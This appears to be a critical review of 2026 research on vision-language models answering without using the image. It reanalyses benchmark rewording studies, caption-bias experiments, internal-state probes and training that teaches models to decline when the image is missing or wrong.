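Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images the same and changed the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 images from existing benchmarks. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth was based on the image alone so that its wording would contain as few clues to the answer as possible. All 11 models scored lowest on the fourth type. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

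The paper attributes the drop to reliance on the text, but its own control is evidence against this. Without the images, six of the smaller models got only 1% to 9% right, even on the original questions, where they scored between 40% and 69% with the images. Since the text alone produced so few correct answers on the original questions, losing its clues can't explain a drop of 30 or 40 points. The scores probably dropped because the new questions are harder. Claude rated the original questions 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty and the hardest new ones 4.1, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini had written for the hardest ones.

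The control is still useful because its results differ greatly from those in *Mirage*, where models scored 32% to 50% on multiple-choice questions without images. In the control, the questions were open-ended and the models were smaller. Guesses are rarely correct when there are no options to choose from, so image-free accuracy depends heavily on a test's format.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tried to locate the point at which expectation overrides the image. Their models fill a blank in a caption. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model given only the text fills in "volleyball". The researchers call a case biased if the model gives the same wrong word when the picture is added, and unbiased if it switches to the correct one.

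They also asked yes/no questions about each picture. The table gives accuracy in biased and then in unbiased cases.

| Model | Is soccer being played? | Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball? | Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9% / 98.7% | 87.5% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1% / 78.2% | 74.4% / 89.4% | 25.6% / 57.6% |
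| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4% / 93.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% | 25.0% / 52.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8% / 95.4% | 83.8% / 97.5% | 29.7% / 61.1% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that biased models usually see who is doing what, but fail to reject the misleading alternative. The table doesn't establish that the models see who is doing what. The right answer is "yes" to every question in the first two columns and "no" to every question in the last, so a model that always says "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The scores in the biased cases look similar.

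The researchers also examined cases where a model answered all the yes/no questions correctly, which is much better evidence that it has interpreted the picture correctly. In these cases, the five models they tested completed the caption correctly between 90% and 98% of the time. Accuracy was only 2 to 8 points lower when the model's text-only preference for the wrong word was very strong. So expectation seldom overrides what a model has recognised. The main problem in this experiment seems to be that models fail to work out from the picture who is doing what. The researchers add that larger models are better at using the image to overrule a misleading caption.

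### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model may give the same answer with or without the image, so the text of the answer won't show whether the model used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of image use in the internal states of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. Small changes to a question's wording sometimes changed the label, so they could pair two versions of a question about the same image with different labels.

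They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal state while it had the image. Chance accuracy was 50%. On the paired questions, linear probes of the main internal state were 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, and between 57% and 68% accurate on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59% on VQA-RAD, so the internal states seem to contain information that the words don't. The probes' advantage over this classifier was smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 1 to 12 points.

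Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, and reached 97% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. But the labels depended on whether the model declined to answer without the image, so a probe given the image-free state may only need to detect that the model is declining.

The labels are the larger problem, because a model that guesses "pneumonia" without the X-ray and then finds pneumonia on it gets the same label as a model that never looks at the X-ray. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are a stand-in and their evidence is correlational. The probes may detect whether the model would answer a question without the image, rather than whether it is ignoring the image it has been given.

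They also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and removing textual clues from a benchmark would not prevent this. Their main evidence is that the probes work best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues to the answer. They also point out that 98% of the mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD were to questions that seem to need the image, compared with about half on the other two benchmarks. But the share was 99% for the *non*-mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, so the high figure reflects the benchmark's mix of questions. They present the idea as a hypothesis, and testing it would require changing the internal states and observing the effect on the answers.

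### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training leaves models prone to mirages. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach without using the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, one of them right 90% of the time, and the image always settles which. Then ignoring the image costs 0.33 units of loss per question, compared with 0.69 if the answers were equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains in training from looking. It always gains something if the image is informative, so this explains a weak incentive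 to look and not a complete failure to do so.

Ordinary training data also contains no questions with a missing or wrong image, so models aren't taught how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. They first trained the model to match questions with the right images, then paired each question in turn with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an unrelated image. They trained the model to answer when the image was the right one and decline otherwise.

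They applied this training to ten models, some with several random seeds. Before training, the models gave mirages on 45% to 88% of the questions with a black or wrong image, and afterwards on 3% to 18%. On MMStar, which the models had not trained on, mirages fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the right images changed by no more than one point. Because accuracy barely changed, the earlier mirages were not evidence that the models couldn't read a valid image.

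The drawback is that a trained model sometimes declines to answer when the image is valid. One model did this on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the random seed. Most of the remaining mirages occur when the image is the wrong one but of the same kind, such as a genuine chest X-ray that is not the one the question is about. These cases are hard for people too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 they judged.
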